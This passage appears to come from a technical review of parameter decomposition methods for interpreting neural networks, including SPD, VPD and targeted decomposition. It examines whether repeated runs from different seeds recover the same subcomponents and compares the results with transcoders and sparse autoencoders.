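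The test also doesn't settle the right number of subcomponents. According to Christensen and Smith, the second value matrix needs several because it has to distinguish 128 tokens, but that requirement doesn't determine that the number should be 11. Choosing 5 parts out of 11 gives 462 combinations, far more than 128, and two directions are enough to place 128 tokens at different points on a circle. The number must come from the trained weights and the method's objective. Christensen and Smith note that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes mainly from removing parts.

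Christensen and Smith also applied the method to GPT-2-small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model is unnecessary, and the method could use the unneeded parts to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the same answers. To discourage this, they added a loss computed with a random selection of layers replaced by their decomposed versions, so that the decomposed layers have to work alongside the original ones.

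The result had 96 active subcomponents, a reported 99% reduction in size, with the caveat that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position. In the first layer's MLP, two subcomponents were active only for "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and barely affected other examples. Asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered Tiger Woods. The experiment shows that these directions matter for the two facts, but there is no known mechanism to compare them with.

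### Reaching one answer and excluding others

When a run ends at the expected decomposition, it shows that the method can get there, but other runs on the same network might end elsewhere, and the objective might have other minima that are just as good. Testing for this requires many decompositions of the same trained network from different random starts. If 26% of runs ended elsewhere, ten runs would still all agree about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 agreeing runs.

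Researchers have varied seeds and settings to different extents:

- **SPD.** Bushnaq and colleagues say that the superposition results held across seeds and that the two- and three-layer results did not. They also varied the importance coefficient in the one-layer compressed-computation network.
- **APD.** Braun and colleagues compared two values for the number of active parts, and say that this number and the coefficients in the loss had a significant influence. The batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training mattered little.
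- **The toy transformer.** Christensen and Smith report one set of subcomponent counts, and compare the decomposition with a series of low-rank approximations. SPD needed fewer parts to match the original output.

When decomposition runs on a toy model disagree, we can find out why. We can write down the expected decomposition, calculate its loss and compare it with the loss of a run that reached a different one. If the other run has a higher loss, the optimiser got stuck. If the losses are equal, the objective allows both answers, and better optimisation won't help. The seed dependence that Bushnaq and colleagues saw in deeper networks could have either cause.

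Tuning makes these successes harder to generalise. Braun and colleagues often had to tune APD extensively before it found the correct solution, which they could recognise only because they knew what to look for. Nobody can tune a method that way on a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using what little is known, such as the expectation that a language model's embedding matrix has one mechanism for each word in the vocabulary. They also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single component. This would be a useful check on the settings, but the inserted matrix is used on every token, while the mechanisms researchers most want to find are used on very few.

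## Repeated decompositions of one language model

Running parameter decomposition again on the same trained network, from a different random seed, is the most direct test of whether it returns one answer. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with VPD on their small language model. The runs agreed far more than they would by chance, but much less than if both had found the same parts.

### The network and its parts

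The model is a four-layer transformer trained on text from the Pile, a public collection. Each layer has six attention heads of dimension 128 and an MLP with 3,072 neurons, and the residual stream has 768 coordinates. About 39 million of the 67 million weights are in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, which the model reuses to turn vectors back into tokens. VPD decomposed only the other 24 matrices, which are the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer and the two matrices of each MLP.

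Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The network needed an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%. Only 848 of the live subcomponents were in the second layer, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent is active on the word "it". Another query subcomponent and another key subcomponent are active on more than 96% of tokens, and together they make several heads attend to recent positions. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no comparable effect.

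### A second seed

Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs using the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which matches each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in the other. They calculated it for whole subcomponents u vᵀ, for the vectors u and v separately, and for the groups formed by their clustering method. As a baseline, they used the MMCS of untrained subcomponents.

They ran the same comparison on transcoders, which are wide, sparse layers trained to imitate a network's MLPs. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers.

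| Objects compared between seeds | MMCS after training | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subcomponents u vᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Vectors u, which a subcomponent writes | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Vectors v, which a subcomponent reads | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
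| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 | – |

The baseline of 0.13 is about what we would expect by chance. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, and the closest of 1,000 random directions to a given one scores about 0.12.

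Whole subcomponents must score lower than their vectors because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is a product:

cos(u vᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′).

The cosine similarity between two subcomponents u vᵀ is the product of the cosine similarities of their u vectors and their v vectors, so it can't be larger than either. If both vectors match with a cosine of 0.5, the matrices match with only 0.25. The score can be lower still if the best matches for u and v belong to different subcomponents. (Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves u vᵀ the same, so a fair comparison of single vectors has to ignore signs.) A whole-subcomponent score of 0.28 is therefore consistent with vector scores of about 0.5. The whole-subcomponent score is more relevant because a subcomponent's role depends on both what it reads and what it writes.

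The training loss strongly affected how well transcoders agreed across seeds. Those trained to reproduce the activations at every layer agreed much better than those trained only to preserve the final output. VPD also trains on the final output, and its vectors agreed slightly better than the transcoders trained that way.

Reproducibility and faithfulness do not always go together, however. Bushnaq and colleagues tested per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output, on both the original activations and activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The best of these transcoders raised the model's loss by 0.18 to 0.32 in the setting they had trained for, but by 1.6 to 3.5 in the other. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting tried, even though its agreement across seeds was about as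 low as theirs. Low agreement therefore does not by itself show that the parts are artifacts of training.

### What the average leaves out

An MMCS of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent has a weak counterpart in the other run, or that some have a close one and the rest have none. If a quarter of the subcomponents had a best match of 0.95 and the rest had a best match of 0.05, the average would be about 0.28.

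The table suggests that some subcomponents recur much better than others. If every subcomponent had the average vector scores, the score for whole subcomponents could be at most 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.25. The actual score is higher, so the subcomponents with a good match for u must also tend to have a good match for v. This inference assumes that the vector scores ignore signs.

The MMCS can also be low when two runs find the same larger object but divide it differently. The axis pair and the 45° pair from the earlier example both sum to the 2 × 2 identity matrix, but each matrix in one pair has a similarity of only 0.5 with its best match in the other. In 16 dimensions, there is a set of 16 perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all 1/4 or −1/4. Each rank-one matrix from this set has a similarity of 1/16 ≈ 0.06 with every matrix from the axis set, although both sets sum to the same identity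 matrix.

Comparing groups of subcomponents instead of single ones should remove this effect if the groups are right, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either runs rarely differ in this way, or the clustering did not group the right subcomponents. The second explanation is plausible because the clustering involves random choices and its main setting is largely untuned.

Finally, the comparison covers only the directions of the subcomponents' vectors, not what the subcomponents do. Two runs could each contain a query subcomponent for forms of "to be" with rather different vectors, particularly if the activations rarely vary along the directions in which the vectors differ. Comparing the tokens on which subcomponents are important would detect such cases.

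### Why two runs can differ

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) lists five reasons why decompositions of one model may differ. The last column adds a way to check for each.

| Reason | What differs between the runs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful parts | Each run invents a computation that happens to give the right outputs | Remove unimportant parts in the most damaging combinations |
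| Drift | The parts of two matrices change together, so that the changes cancel | Combine the parts of one matrix with the original weights of the other |
| Mechanisms of high rank | The rank-one pieces, but not their sum | Compare the sums |
| Merging | Two mechanisms appear as one part in one run | Add data that uses one without the other |
| Unfinished training | Parts that haven't settled | Train for longer |

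In drift, the decomposed queries and keys rotate together and the attention scores stay the same, as in a change of basis inside an attention head. The removal rule is supposed to prevent this. An adversary can restore any amount of the original weights, so the decomposed keys must also work with the original queries. Vigouroux and Sharkey still found that the u vectors of query and key matrices were consistently less reproducible than other vectors, so some drift seems to remain.

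Only the third reason is clearly harmless, because both runs then describe the same mechanism in different bases. Merging changes the level of detail, and the other three reasons are faults in the decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues also raise the possibility, mentioned earlier, that there is a space of equally good and faithful decompositions. They are unsure how much emphasis to put on the seed scores, and they think the same could be true of transcoders and sparse autoencoders.

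Redundancy can produce such a tie. In the earlier function a + b − ab, with a = b = 1, either weight is enough to produce the output, so the objective requires only one of them to be marked important, and the loss is the same for either. One run might therefore mark a as important and another b, and neither result would show that the network has two ways of producing the output.

To test whether this happens in practice, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number, and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to copy the number on its own. Their decomposition method missed many of the attention subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs that it missed redundant mechanisms in a language model.

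The optimiser also affects the result. To keep gradients from becoming zero, SPD let masks fall slightly below 0, so a subcomponent could be reversed as well as removed. After Bushnaq and colleagues changed this so that masks stop at 0, the spurious extra subcomponents that SPD had produced in a toy model at high importance coefficients largely disappeared. Some disagreement between VPD runs may have similar causes. Two runs that reached equal losses with different parts would support the idea of a space of solutions, but the seed comparison includes only similarities, not losses.

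### The number of parts is stable

Runs of different sizes are much more consistent in the number of parts they find. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number that were active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active units grew roughly in proportion to the number supplied.

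Growth of this kind often comes from feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. To measure it, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the percentage of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a decomposition eight times as large. Two parts matched if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The percentage was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD.

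These percentages overstate the difference in splitting. A subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and the average best match between the u vectors of two seeds is only 0.48, just below the threshold. Many VPD subcomponents probably had no match in the larger run, so few could have had two matches. The number of active subcomponents stayed constant, which is better evidence against splitting. The removal rule gives a reason to expect this, because narrow copies of a general part would interfere when the adversary switches them on together.

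Runs that keep the same number of parts but produce different vectors could be representing the same mechanism in different bases, just as every basis of a plane has two vectors. But the penalties on importance and frequency could also determine the number of parts, whatever mechanism the network contains. Comparing runs at several penalty strengths would help separate these explanations.

### Whether the runs are good enough to be alternatives

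Two decompositions are equally good alternatives only if both reproduce the network well. Bushnaq and colleagues tested theirs by replacing the 24 weight matrices with subcomponents, leaving out the remainder Δ, and measuring the loss on new text. They also report how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of the original training |
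|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly. Using only those selected as important raises the loss by 0.23 to 0.31, so the rest still contribute to the model's performance. Different runs could distribute that contribution differently among the subcomponents.

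In the more demanding adversarial test, the KL divergence from the original outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation to 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8. At 320 steps, then, removing only parts that the method classifies as unimportant makes the model much worse than random guessing.

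Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that decompositions can be made much more robust than this, though they don't want complete robustness, for the reasons given earlier. They suggest requiring robustness against the removals a researcher might actually carry out. Under that standard, a decomposition that fails only after hundreds of steps of deliberate search could still be useful.

The weakness matters for uniqueness because a loose test lets more decompositions pass, much as a larger tolerance ε lets more weight settings count as equivalent. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore disappear under a stricter test. The seed scores show that VPD as trained doesn't return a single decomposition, but they don't show that its requirements, fully enforced, would allow many.

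### Decomposing for chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement when they decomposed only the part of the same model that handles a few chosen inputs. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, trains on two streams of text:

1. On the chosen inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the model's output while the adversary removes any amount of the remainder Δ.
2. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully in place and handles everything else, so the subcomponents only have to avoid interfering.

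The second stream is necessary because a few inputs leave most directions in weight space undetermined. For example, if every chosen input to a matrix has x₂ = 0, the second column of each subcomponent can contain anything. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this problem in a larger, 12-layer transformer. When they decomposed it without using ordinary text, the subcomponents reproduced the outputs on the chosen inputs, but removing any of them damaged the model's predictions on other text. After adding ordinary text, they could remove the subcomponents for one memorised phrase with almost no change to the model's other predictions.

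The seed test on the four-layer model used the inputs "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different seeds agreed strongly, especially in the v vectors. Vigouroux and Sharkey matched whole subcomponents first and then compared their vectors, which is stricter than finding the best match for each vector separately.

They also decomposed the model for each phrase alone. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both phrases together, 69 had a strong match in the single-phrase runs: 18 only in the "numpy" run, 19 only in the "pandas" run and 32 in both.

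This consistency is partly a result of the narrow task. The phrases have three tokens each and share the first, and the model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. Each matrix therefore receives only five different activation vectors, and has an average of about three subcomponents to process them. The full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same inputs, 22 times as many as the targeted version. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the targeted version merges mechanisms that always act together on the chosen data. The runs therefore agree on a much coarser description of the model than the full decomposition gives.

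The chosen inputs also determine what the method finds. In the five-input toy model with the extra identity matrix, a decomposition for one input recovered only the part of the identity matrix that copies that input's hidden vector. A decomposition for three inputs recovered the whole matrix.

An edit gives better evidence that the parts correspond to something in the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents in the 12-layer model, each with one subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the directions that the two subcomponents write. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The training objective doesn't require parts that can be swapped in this way. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, and another decomposition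 of the same weights might allow the same edit.

### Using activations to choose among decompositions

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow the choice among the many decompositions that weights alone allow. The method learns a sparse list of features for the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with a rank-one matrix that is active exactly when the feature is. Training requires the features to reproduce the residual stream, and the active matrices to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they come from. Cao and colleagues drop two of VPD's requirements, that the parts sum to the original weights and that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

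They applied the method to one matrix in each of three models. On the largest, Qwen-3-8B, a language model judge was given four text passages that activated a part and one that didn't, and it identified the odd one in 57% of trials, compared with 22% for VPD and 20% by chance. Deleting the parts most closely tied to one feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as deleting random parts did. For VPD the ratio was 0.9.

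Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, on single matrices and with their own settings, which may partly explain its poor results. Their main experiments measure how interpretable, distinct and editable the parts are, but not whether a second seed would find the same parts. Their method constrains the parts more tightly by tying them to features, so if the features vary between seeds, the parts could vary too.

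Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer learn partly different features when the random seed changes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in almost all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

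Removing a set of stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable features are active. The unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, while the stable ones more often represented phrases and grammatical constructions.

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same subspace, and that each run represents it in a different basis. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked almost as well on another. But the shared subspace has an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full dimension, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it.

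Measuring how often each subcomponent recurs over many runs would show whether an important core returns every time, which VPD's average of 0.28 cannot show. Repeating a full decomposition takes a lot of computation, but Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition of everything the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, took only about 7% as much and found 1,638 subcomponents. A task of that size would be a harder test of agreement between seeds than two memorised phrases, and would still need little enough computation to repeat many times.
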